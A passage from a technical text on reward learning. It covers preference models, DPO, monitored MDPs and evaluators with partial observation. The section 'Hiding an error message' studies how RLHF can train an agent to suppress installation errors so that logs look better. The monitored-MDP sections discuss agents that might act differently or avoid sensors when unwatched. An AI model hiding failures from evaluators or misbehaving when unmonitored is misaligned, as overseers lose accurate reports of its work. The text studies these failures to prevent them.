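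Without noise, how much comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the decision process. Skalse and colleagues prove that the order of all fragments never reveals the scale of the reward, and at worst reveals only the order of the individual rewards and which of them are positive, zero or negative. The gamble is a worst case, but the running example falls between these extremes because discounting lets the learner compare the sizes of rewards. Finishing after a delay of six steps returns 0.9⁶ × 2 = 1.06 and beats stopping at once, while a delay of seven steps returns 0.96 and does not. If the learner knows that "stop" gives 1, the order of all fragments places x between 1.88 and 2.09.

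Comparisons made without mistakes can also reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, if people compare lotteries over complete trajectories. A person who is indifferent between stopping and a lottery with a 56% chance of "go, finish" and a 44% chance of looping values stopping 56% as much as finishing, since looping is worth nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over such lotteries determine the reward except for its scale, the rewards for unreachable steps, and shaping whose potential is equal at all start states.

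| What people compare | Answers | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Partial returns of fragments of any length | logistic noise | rewards of impossible steps |
| Returns of complete trajectories from the start | logistic noise | shaping with equal potential at all start states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Expected returns of lotteries over such trajectories | no errors | the same, plus scale |
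| Partial returns of fragments of any length | no errors | rewards of impossible steps; at least scale; at most anything that keeps the order and zero |
| Regrets of segments of equal length | logistic noise | shaping and successor redistribution |

If the discount factor is known and the process doesn't change, the data in every row except the fourth are enough to find an optimal policy. Noisy comparisons of partial returns can even distinguish rewards that regret comparisons cannot, such as the earlier pair with the same Q*, where one reward is 11 or −10 depending on the outcome and the other is 0.5 for both outcomes.

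### What people do in the delivery grid

These results describe people who follow one model or the other. To test which model better fits real answers, Knox and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk participants a delivery vehicle on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1 on a white road and −2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The episode ends when the vehicle reaches the destination, which adds 50, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50.

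The participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts, practised on other maps, and drove the vehicle for two episodes on the map used for the comparisons. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, and could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing a segment. Knox and colleagues removed the "can't tell" answers and the participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

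Because the researchers had set the reward, they could compute both partial return and regret for every segment. They then fitted one scaling factor per model and measured the loss on answers held out from the fitting:

| Model | Mean loss per comparison |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Start and end states also mattered on their own. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to favour the segment whose state value had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Regret is therefore the better description, but not a close one. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the observed answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. (Each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, however good the model.)

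Fitting a reward with the regret model is harder because the loss depends on Q*, which changes with each candidate reward. To avoid solving the decision process again at every training step, Knox and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and compute in advance the expected feature totals of a fixed collection of policies. For any weights, the highest value among these policies approximates the optimal value from below. They then replace the maximum with a smooth weighted average so that they can use gradient methods.

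Each model learned a reward separately from each of several equal parts of the human answers. With parts of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, meaning policies that closed at least 90% of the gap between random and optimal performance. With parts of about 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest parts. In 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, each model learned from simulated answers that it had generated itself, and the regret model did better at every dataset size.

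Knox and colleagues gave partial return one advantage in the human comparison. They collected a second batch of pairs solely to help that model, which had produced policies worse than acting at random without those pairs. However, all the human data come from one deterministic task whose rewards the participants had just studied.

### What the regret model assumes about people

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Someone who doesn't know that "finish" is available in s1 has no reason to think that "go" was a good decision. Knox and colleagues compare this assumption with the usual one in imitation learning, that demonstrators are optimal or nearly so, and expect the regret model's assumption to be less accurate when people have less expertise. They designed the delivery grid so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is usually hard to find, so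 the model performed well even though its assumption was partly false. A separate problem arises when evaluators see only part of the behaviour.

The regret model also assumes that people favour good decisions over good luck. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, it predicts that people will disapprove, whereas the partial-return model predicts that they will approve. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose. They suggest using the deterministic regret formula even in random environments for people who judge outcomes but still care about where a segment starts and ends, because this formula doesn't subtract the effects of luck.

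### Mistaking advantage for reward

In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues point out that the partial-return and regret models have the same form. Each models the probability of a preference as a logistic function of the difference between the two segments' sums Σ g(s, a), where g is the reward in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage, A*, in the regret model, so the fitting procedure is identical. If people judge by regret, the many systems built on partial return therefore learn an estimate of A*, which their developers take to be a reward.

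Using the exact optimal advantage function A* as a reward preserves the optimal policies. Using an estimate of A* is less safe. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change comparisons of equally long segments, so the estimate's largest value in each state need not be 0, as it is for A*.

In the running example, suppose the estimate is 0.3 too high for every action in s0 and s1, giving −0.5 for "stop", 0.3 for "go", 0.3 for "finish" and −0.08 for "back". A planner with γ = 0.9 that treats these numbers as rewards values going then finishing at 0.57 and looping forever at 1.2, so it loops. If the estimate is instead 1 too low, stopping is worth −1.8 and going then finishing is worth −1.9, so the planner stops at once. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state makes neither mistake, because adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change which one is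 highest.

Knox and colleagues trace this harm to loops, which are segments that return to their starting state. In an undiscounted deterministic task, if any loop has a positive total under the estimate, the planner can collect unlimited estimated reward by repeating it and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the planner always finishes, even when continuing would be better. Planning with the estimate and simply taking the highest-valued action gave different returns in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The sign of the largest loop total correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of those 75 runs.

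Their remedy is to include segments that run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each step after termination. These steps fix the zero point, as the empty fragment does in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. In tests on 30 grid worlds, including these segments moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. It also improved the policies of planners that used the estimate as a reward.

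A more direct fix is to subtract the highest estimate in each state, which restores the right policy whenever people answered according to regret. Knox and colleagues advise against this because nobody can be sure that people answered this way. If people instead judged the running example by partial return, g would be the true reward. Subtracting the maximum in each state would then give 0 for "stop" and −1 for "go", and the agent would stop.

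Knox and colleagues think this explains why partial return works well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly. In their tests, Q-learning was also faster with an estimate of A* than with the true reward. But they caution that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains, even with the remedy.

### Language models as one-step problems

Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale. They usually treat a prompt x as the state and a complete response y as a single action that ends the episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. The reward r(x, y) scores each answer, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the scores into the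 probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

The score typically comes from a pretrained language model that summarises the prompt and response as a list of several thousand numbers. If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists. Liu and colleagues note that the data identify only the weights that affect these differences, because any feature with the same value for both responses cancels out.

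Since both responses answer the same prompt, the data also leave a separate constant free for every prompt. This becomes visible in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the explicit reward model. Suppose that the developer wants high reward but penalises departures from a reference model π_ref, with weight 1/β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)), and solving for the reward gives

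r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the cross-entropy loss with the log ratio and trains the policy directly. If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, the implied odds of preferring the first at β = 1 are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

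A small example in Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows what happens to the missing term. The owner of an engine can keep or replace it, at low or high mileage, and comparisons take place only within each mileage level:

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reward implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| low | replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| high | keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
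| high | replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The implied rewards give exactly the right differences within each mileage level, 1.5 and 0.7. Between levels, they make keeping a high-mileage engine look better than keeping a low-mileage one, although the true reward for keeping the high-mileage engine is much lower. This error does no harm if the agent never influences the next state, but the agent does influence it in a real engine problem or a conversation.

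A chat with several turns is a sequential problem, because each response affects what the user writes next. In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues note that developers optimise each response as if the conversation ended there, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, and rarely explain why. If people judge by regret, the learned score is an optimal advantage, and choosing the response with the highest score is right for any γ, so the same code can be used with a different justification. Under this interpretation, however, people giving feedback would have the difficult task of judging each response by how well the rest of the conversation could go.

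### Language models token by token

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* therefore treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with a special token that ends the response. Transitions are deterministic, and people compare finished responses to the same prompt. Under these conditions, the partial-return and regret models predict the same preferences.

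At each step, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible token and chooses a token with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its logit. The maximum causal entropy policy has the same form, with the soft action value (soft Q*) in place of the logit. Any table of soft action values in this token-by-token process belongs to some reward, so the logits of any language model are the soft action values of some reward. The remaining task is to find logits whose reward matches people's preferences.

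With a penalty for departing from the reference model, the soft Bellman equation for token a in state s, leading to s′, is

Q^soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) · log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

where V is the soft maximum of the next action values and is 0 once the response has ended. Since (1/β) · log π(a | s) equals Q^soft(s, a) − V(s), the reward is

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V(s) − V(s′)

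The per-token log ratio that DPO fits equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), which is an optimal advantage for the penalised problem. Summing this ratio over a whole response cancels every V except the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses and so drops out when they are compared. The result is the DPO loss, now derived for single tokens.

This fits the theorem on complete trajectories. Comparisons of finished responses cannot distinguish token rewards that differ only by shaping, so they cannot show at which token the person considers a reward earned. For example, adding a constant to all the logits in one state changes the implied Q* and reward but not the policy. The comparisons can determine the advantages, because shaping doesn't change those.

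*From r to Q\** tests whether a model trained with DPO can identify the wrong tokens in a summary after receiving feedback only on whole summaries. It inserts two errors, a salary of 250,000 dollars and a management position, into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The implied rewards of the 2.8-billion-parameter model identify the tokens that contain the errors. *From r to Q\** gives only a handful of examples and calls for larger studies.

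A second experiment searches for the most probable response instead of sampling one. By the same algebra, this is a search for high learned reward. Keeping five candidate texts at each step raised the model's win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and worse, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

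The derivation depends on deterministic transitions. In a chat with several turns, the next state includes the user's next message, which the model cannot predict exactly. The V terms then cancel only on average, so the sum also includes random variation from the user's replies.

### One reward for many people

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens when these people want different things. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

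No reward can reproduce these shares, because the reward differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always sum to 0, while the log odds around the cycle sum to 3 · log 2, about 2.08. The best reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor by about 0.057 per comparison, and more data from the same people would not reduce this gap.

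Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of a reward model into two parts. The first arises when the model's features fail to distinguish responses that people judge differently, and the second when no single reward fits the preferences among the responses that the features do distinguish. They show that richer features reduce the first part but raise a lower bound on the second, because they expose more cycles in the preferences. In experiments on three real preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

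In the three-response example, the total excess loss is 0.057 with either set of features. It comes from the first part when the features don't distinguish A from C, and from the second when they separate all three responses. More generally, if the richer features include everything in the coarser ones, any reward built on the coarser features can also be built on the richer ones. The richer features therefore cannot have a higher minimum loss unless a further restriction rules out some of those rewards. The intermediate optimum must come from such restrictions, from representations that don't build on one another, or from how the rewards were fitted.

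## When rewards or states are only partly observed

Models of comparison data assume that people see everything that matters in both segments, and standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent receives a reward after every step. In practice, supervisors are sometimes absent, sensors cover only some rooms, and people judge software agents from incomplete logs. The true reward still determines how good the behaviour is, but some of the evidence about it is missing, and the agent's actions can affect which evidence is missing.

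### Monitored decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to agents that see only some of their rewards. Its example is a household robot that learns from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative feedback, but the spill is just as bad. It should not conclude that anything is acceptable when nobody is watching, or that it can improve its results by avoiding the sensors.

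A monitored MDP combines two processes, an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary MDP that produces a reward e_t at each step. The monitor has its own states (such as whether a sensor is on), actions (such as asking for feedback), transitions and rewards m_t, which are often penalties for monitoring. The monitor's next state can depend on the environment. For example, a sensor may work only when a robot is nearby.

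At each step, the agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process. It then receives m_t and a reading of e_t, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". A monitor function determines the reading from e_t and the monitor's state and action. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t · (e_t + m_t)

This sum includes every environment reward, whether or not the agent saw it. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every reading equals the environment reward and monitoring carries no penalty. Sparse rewards differ from unobserved ones because an agent that gets 0 on most steps knows that those steps were worth 0.

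### The button example

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see the coins' values but subtracts 1 from its reward at each step. If the discount factor is high enough, the optimal policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, because the coin adds to the agent's total reward even if the agent never sees its value.

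The running example has a similar structure, with "stop" as the small coin and "finish" as the large one. Suppose the agent can press a button while taking any action, and this turns the monitor on from the next step until the run ends. Each step with the monitor on reveals that step's reward and carries a penalty of 1.

| Plan | True objective | Value if ⊥ counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, monitor off | 1 | 0 |
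| Go, then finish, monitor off | 1.8 | 0 |
| Go while pressing the button, then finish | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loop forever, monitor off | 0 | 0 |

An agent that treats unobserved rewards as zero chooses the third plan and presses the button in every run, which halves its return. If monitoring carried a penalty of 3 per step, the agent would leave the monitor off and be indifferent between stopping, finishing and looping. When the hidden rewards are negative, the same mistake makes bad actions look harmless as long as the monitor gives no reading.

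Optimism, a common way to encourage exploration, also fails here. An optimistic agent assigns high values to actions it knows little about, tries them and corrects its estimates. Suppose it knows that "go" and "back" give 0 and assumes that "stop" and "finish" each give 5. Stopping with the monitor off then looks best, with an estimated value of 5, compared with 4.5 for going and finishing with the monitor off and 3.6 for going and finishing with it on. The agent stops, sees a blank, and has no reason to revise its estimate. It can repeat this forever, earning 1 per run instead of 1.8.

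The agent can solve this problem by learning a separate model of the environment reward from the readings it receives. The environment reward doesn't depend on the monitor, so the agent can use a reading of "finish" with the monitor on to learn what "finish" is worth with the monitor off. Parisi and colleagues therefore use the estimated reward in place of the missing one when they update the agent's action values.

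The agent still has to collect the readings. To see the reward for "finish", it has to run the third plan once, which earns 0.9 less than the optimum. To see the reward for "stop", it has to go while pressing the button, come back and then stop, which earns −0.9, or 2.7 less than the optimum. These rewards never vary, so the agent needs only one reading of each and doesn't have to press the button again.

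### When the readings are sufficient

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, list four conditions under which learning with a table of estimated rewards converges to an optimal policy:

- The environment has a finite or countably infinite number of states and actions.
- With unlimited exploration, the agent can visit each combination of environment and monitor states infinitely often.
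- For every environment state and action, the agent has some chance of observing the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, so each reading is either the true reward or ⊥.

The button example satisfies the third condition even though the monitor starts each run off, because the agent can turn it on and return to s0.

Earlier work had studied narrower problems. Krueger and colleagues studied active reinforcement learning, in which the agent chooses at each step whether to accept a penalty to see its reward, and always sees the reward if it does. A monitored MDP also covers feedback that depends on chance or on a sequence of earlier actions.

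*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) drops the assumption that observed rewards are accurate. The agent always gets a reading, but a faulty sensor may make it wrong. If a sensor wrongly reports a reward of 5 for "back", an agent that maximises its readings will loop forever and earn no true reward. Everitt and colleagues found that additional sources of evidence, such as demonstrations, can sometimes overcome the problem, and that choosing randomly among options with high readings can limit the damage.

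The third condition fails if the agent can never observe some of the rewards. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they agree on every reward the agent could observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a monitored MDP solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every reward function indistinguishable from the true one, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, every policy is optimal for at least one of these reward functions. This happens when no reward is ever observable and monitoring is free, because the reward could then be zero everywhere, which would make every policy optimal.

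*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses "unsolvable" more broadly, for any process with at least one reward that the agent can never observe. A process can be solvable under the first definition but unsolvable under this one. For example, suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, has seen that one gives the highest possible reward, and can never observe the other's reward. The action with the known reward is optimal whatever the other gives.

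Kazemipour and colleagues define a minimax-optimal policy for processes in which some rewards are never observable. They assume that each environment reward lies in a known range and set every never-observable reward to the bottom of that range. The minimax-optimal policy is the optimal policy of the resulting process.

The optimal policy in the pessimistic process has the highest worst-case value. Lowering a reward can never raise a policy's value, because discounted visit counts are never negative. Each policy's value in the pessimistic process is therefore the lowest it could have under any indistinguishable reward function.

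Suppose that, in the running example, the agent can never observe the reward for "finish" and knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 2. In the worst case, going and finishing is worth 0, so the minimax-optimal policy stops and earns 1. This is 0.8 less than the best policy earns under the true reward, but stopping is optimal under the rival candidate. The rule depends only on the bottom of the range, so the agent would still stop if "finish" could give as much as 200.

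### Algorithms and experiments

Parisi and colleagues' directed exploration method, from June 2024, keeps exploration separate from the estimated values. The agent counts how often it has tried each pair of joint state and action, and chooses the least-tried pair as its goal. It heads for the goal if log(t) divided by the goal's count exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if any pair has fewer than 7 visits, and at step 1,000,000 if any has fewer than 14. Exploration never ends, but it takes up a shrinking share of the steps. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, and report that it outperformed existing methods on a collection of small environments.

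This method explores all pairs evenly, even those whose rewards the agent already knows well. Kazemipour and colleagues instead estimate a model of the environment and the monitor, and add an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward. The bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations, so quadrupling the observations halves it. If a reward can never be observed, N stays at 0 and the agent would pursue the bonus forever. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has not yet seen.

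That pessimism can make the agent avoid a reward that is merely hard to observe, so a second copy of the exploration procedure periodically takes over to look for rewards not yet observed. Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how much experience a learner needs in a monitored MDP. The bound covers both solvable and unsolvable processes. On more than four dozen benchmarks, their algorithm learned faster than directed exploration, and its advantage was larger when it started with a model of how the monitor worked.

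Tables of estimates become impractical in larger environments. In the preprint of their paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) test a robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, a task with more than 10^18 states. Watering a dry plant gives 1, watering a wet one −1, and spilling water on the floor −0.2. The robot can ask to see its reward on any step for a charge of 0.2. They trained neural networks with three ways of handling missing rewards, using 10 random seeds:

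| Treatment of unseen rewards | Learned monitoring behaviour |
|---|---|
| Predict them with a reward model | soon stops asking |
| Count them as 0 | asks on every step |
| Discard those steps | asks only when watering |

Only the reward model led to the optimal policy. Asking at every step of a 100-step episode subtracts 20 from the robot's total reward. That is almost everything it could earn, since the plants need 16 waterings at the start and about 5 more as they dry out. Counting unseen rewards as 0 only partly explains asking at every step. It makes watering a dry plant appear to give 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it, so asking while watering looks worthwhile. Asking while moving has no such benefit, so an exact planner with the same misunderstanding would ask only when watering.

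A neural reward model can also predict rewards where the agent never observes them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report near-optimal policies in some processes that are formally unsolvable. This is consistent with the definition of unsolvable, which allows an unseen reward to take any value. The network generalises as if similar situations had similar rewards, and the policy is good if they do. If they don't, the network may predict a high reward for something harmful, an error Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralisation.

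To reduce this risk, the method trains several reward models and optimises for the more pessimistic ones. At each update, it samples N models and improves the policy's average value under the k models that give it the lowest values. Suppose five models of the running example predict that "finish" gives 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1 and 0.5. Their average is 1.5, which makes going worth 1.35, more than the 1 from stopping. With k = 2, only the lowest two predictions count. Their average is 0.75, so going is worth about 0.68 and the agent stops. This protects the agent only where the models disagree, not against an error they all share.

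### Evaluators who see part of the behaviour

People who compare behaviour can also lack information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study agents that see the full state, but the human evaluator sees only observations of it. For example, a user may rate a chatbot's answer without having opened the web pages the chatbot read.

In their model, tasks have a fixed length and rewards depend on the state. A run is a sequence of states s, and the evaluator sees a sequence of observations o. If the observations are deterministic, an observation function O gives o = O(s), though several runs may produce the same observations. The evaluator's belief B(s | o) is the probability they assign to run s after seeing o. Their expected return is then

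(BG)(o) = Σ over s of B(s | o) · G(s)

Here, B is a matrix with one row for each observation sequence and one column for each run, and G is the list of true returns. An evaluator who doesn't know the returns can only compare their expectations, so the choice probability in the partial-return model becomes

P(o ≻ o′) = logistic(β · [(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)])

A developer who assumes the evaluator saw everything will fit the standard model to these answers. With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, the learned return of a run s is G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s)), up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the expected value of G_obs, so the agent learns to produce runs that look good to the evaluator.

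### Hiding an error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. Rewards are undiscounted.

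The evaluator sees only a log. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or hidden a failed installation, for a return of −5. An evaluator who assigns probability h to the second case expects a return of 1 − 6h. A visible failure has a return of −4. When the installation fails, hiding the error looks better to the evaluator than showing it if 1 − 6h > −4, which means h < 5/6.

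| Plan after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *success 50%* | *h = 0.5* | *success 10%* | *h = 0.9* |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the installation succeeds half the time and h is 0.5, the best plan is to install CUDA and show any errors, but the standard method hides them. When success is unlikely and the evaluator is very suspicious, the best plan is to stop after the driver. That plan's log looks to the evaluator like a concealed failure, so the standard method instead attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves any errors visible. Lang and colleagues show that if the chance of success is positive but below one in three, the standard method does not choose the best plan at any level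 of suspicion.

They name these two failures after comparing how far the evaluator overestimates or underestimates each run. The overestimation error is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs on the same terms. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives E⁺ and E⁻. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows:

- deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs;
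- overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value J.

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, because it raises E⁺ to 1.5, from 0 under the best plan. The open but ill-advised installation in the second case is overjustification. It lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 but reduces true value by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

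Suppose the observations are deterministic. If a policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and the reference policy is optimal for J but not for J_obs, at least one of the two failures must occur. This follows from the identity

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. Despite its name, deceptive inflation is defined only by the evaluator's errors and the policy's apparent value, not by the agent's intentions.

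The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced each run and updated their beliefs perfectly. Their overestimates and underestimates would then cancel on average, so J_obs would equal J. For example, under the policy that hides errors, a log that mentions only the driver always means a hidden failure, so h should be 1. Lang and colleagues regard such an evaluator as unrealistic.

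### What a correct model of the evaluator leaves open

Suppose the developer knows B and builds it into the preference model. Choice probabilities then determine the differences between entries of BG, because the logistic function is invertible. A candidate return function G̃ predicts the same answers as G exactly when BG̃ and BG differ by a constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so applying B to a constant leaves it unchanged, and G̃ − G − c must therefore lie in the kernel of B, written ker B, which is the set of lists that B maps to zero.

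G̃ must also be the return function of some reward. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each run. Its image, im Γ, contains every possible return function. The candidates that fit are therefore

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, comparisons determine returns up to a constant, as they would with full observation. Otherwise, it can include differences that, unlike potential shaping, change the optimal policy.

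In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, comparisons determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success, which is 10. Rewards of 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors suppressed would fit the comparisons equally well. Under these rewards, with a 50% chance of success, the expected reward is 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for showing them. A developer with a perfect model of the evaluator could therefore still train the agent to hide errors.

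A second example shows why im Γ matters. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so the evaluator cannot distinguish it from no attempt, and ker B includes a list that raises one return and lowers the other. But the return for making no attempt is a sum of state rewards that other, unambiguous runs already determine. It cannot change while the returns of those runs stay fixed, so the list is outside im Γ and the ambiguity is zero.

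Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The standard method found the optimal policy in none of the four settings, while a method that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that setting.

Real beliefs are harder to specify because they vary between people and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the features that matter for the reward instead. They also prove that, when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed B causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Other options are to spend extra resources on fully observing some runs or to let evaluators question the agent, although getting reliable answers from it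 is an unsolved problem.

### Latent states and inexact dynamics

The learner may also be unable to observe the states in the data. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* considers a system that receives text or clicks from a user but cannot observe the user's goals or interpretations. A user's "OK" may follow a helpful answer or a third failed attempt. A reward model that uses only the latest observation cannot distinguish these cases, but using the history allows it to assign different probabilities to the hidden states in each.

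The learner uses Bayes' rule to compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. It predicts the next hidden state from a model of the transitions, then adjusts the prediction after each observation. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, replacing the features of each unseen state with their average under this belief. But the transition and observation models are estimates, so each update adds new error to the error carried over from earlier steps.

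The paper gives a condition under which these errors stay bounded. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference and 0 if two states can never lead to the same place. Let κ_Φ be the corresponding overlap between observations, and define

α = (1 − κ_P) · (4 − 3κ_Φ)

If α is below 1, at most a fraction α of the expected error in the belief carries over to the next step. If each update adds at most c to that error, the expected error after t steps is at most c · (1 + α + … + α^(t−1)), which never exceeds c/(1 − α). With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the limit is 2c.

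The resulting bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from the finite number of comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from errors in the belief, and more comparisons don't remove it while the estimated dynamics stay the same. The third is a bias from regularisation, which keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some features.

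The condition on α is strict. If observations are highly informative, κ_Φ is close to 0 and κ_P must exceed about 0.75, so the current state can have only limited influence on the next one. The running example fails the condition because "go" and "back" are the same action and lead to different states, which makes κ_P equal to 0 and α at least 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs may remain accurate in processes that fail it, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

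## Treating the hidden reward as part of the state

A learner can hold a belief about the reward, just as it can about a hidden state. It starts from a prior, which gives every candidate reward a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the candidates that best predicted the data, and the result is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir worked this out for demonstrations in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so the posterior is

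P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · Π over observed steps of π_R(a | s)

where π_R is the Boltzmann-rational policy for R. Suppose the learner in the running example gives the true reward and the rival candidate equal odds, and β = 1. A demonstrator with the true reward goes from s0 with probability 0.690 and finishes from s1 with probability 0.594. With the rival reward, these probabilities would be 0.453 and 0.401. One run of "go, finish" therefore raises the probability of the true reward from 50% to 69%. At β = 10, the same run raises it to 99.8%, because a careful demonstrator with the rival reward would hardly ever behave this way.

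These figures use choice probabilities that sum to 1 in each state. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats the normalising term as a constant, although the term depends on the reward. When the term is included, one stop in s0 lowers the probability of the true reward to 36%. Without it, the stop would not change the learner's beliefs, because Q* for "stop" is 1 under both rewards.

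Rewards in the same feasible set predict the data equally well, so data never change their relative odds. If an optimal demonstrator goes and finishes, a learner whose prior makes x = 2 three times as likely as x = 3 will have the same odds after a million runs. The reward therefore remains only partially identifiable, and the posterior odds between rewards in the set come entirely from the prior.

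Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior that suits the task, such as a Laplace distribution when most states have rewards near zero. To estimate the posterior, their algorithm takes a random walk over a grid of rewards, accepting each proposed step with a probability that depends on the ratio of the posterior at the proposed rewards to the posterior at the current ones. It replans only when the current policy stops being optimal. In randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

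### When no more evidence will arrive

Policy value is linear in the reward, so each policy's average value under the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that if the learner must commit to a policy and will learn nothing further, the best policy is the one optimal for that mean reward. This policy also has the lowest expected regret, because the average of the best achievable values does not depend on the learner's policy.

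If a learner considers the two candidate rewards equally likely, going is worth 1.125 on average and stopping is worth 1, so the learner chooses to go.

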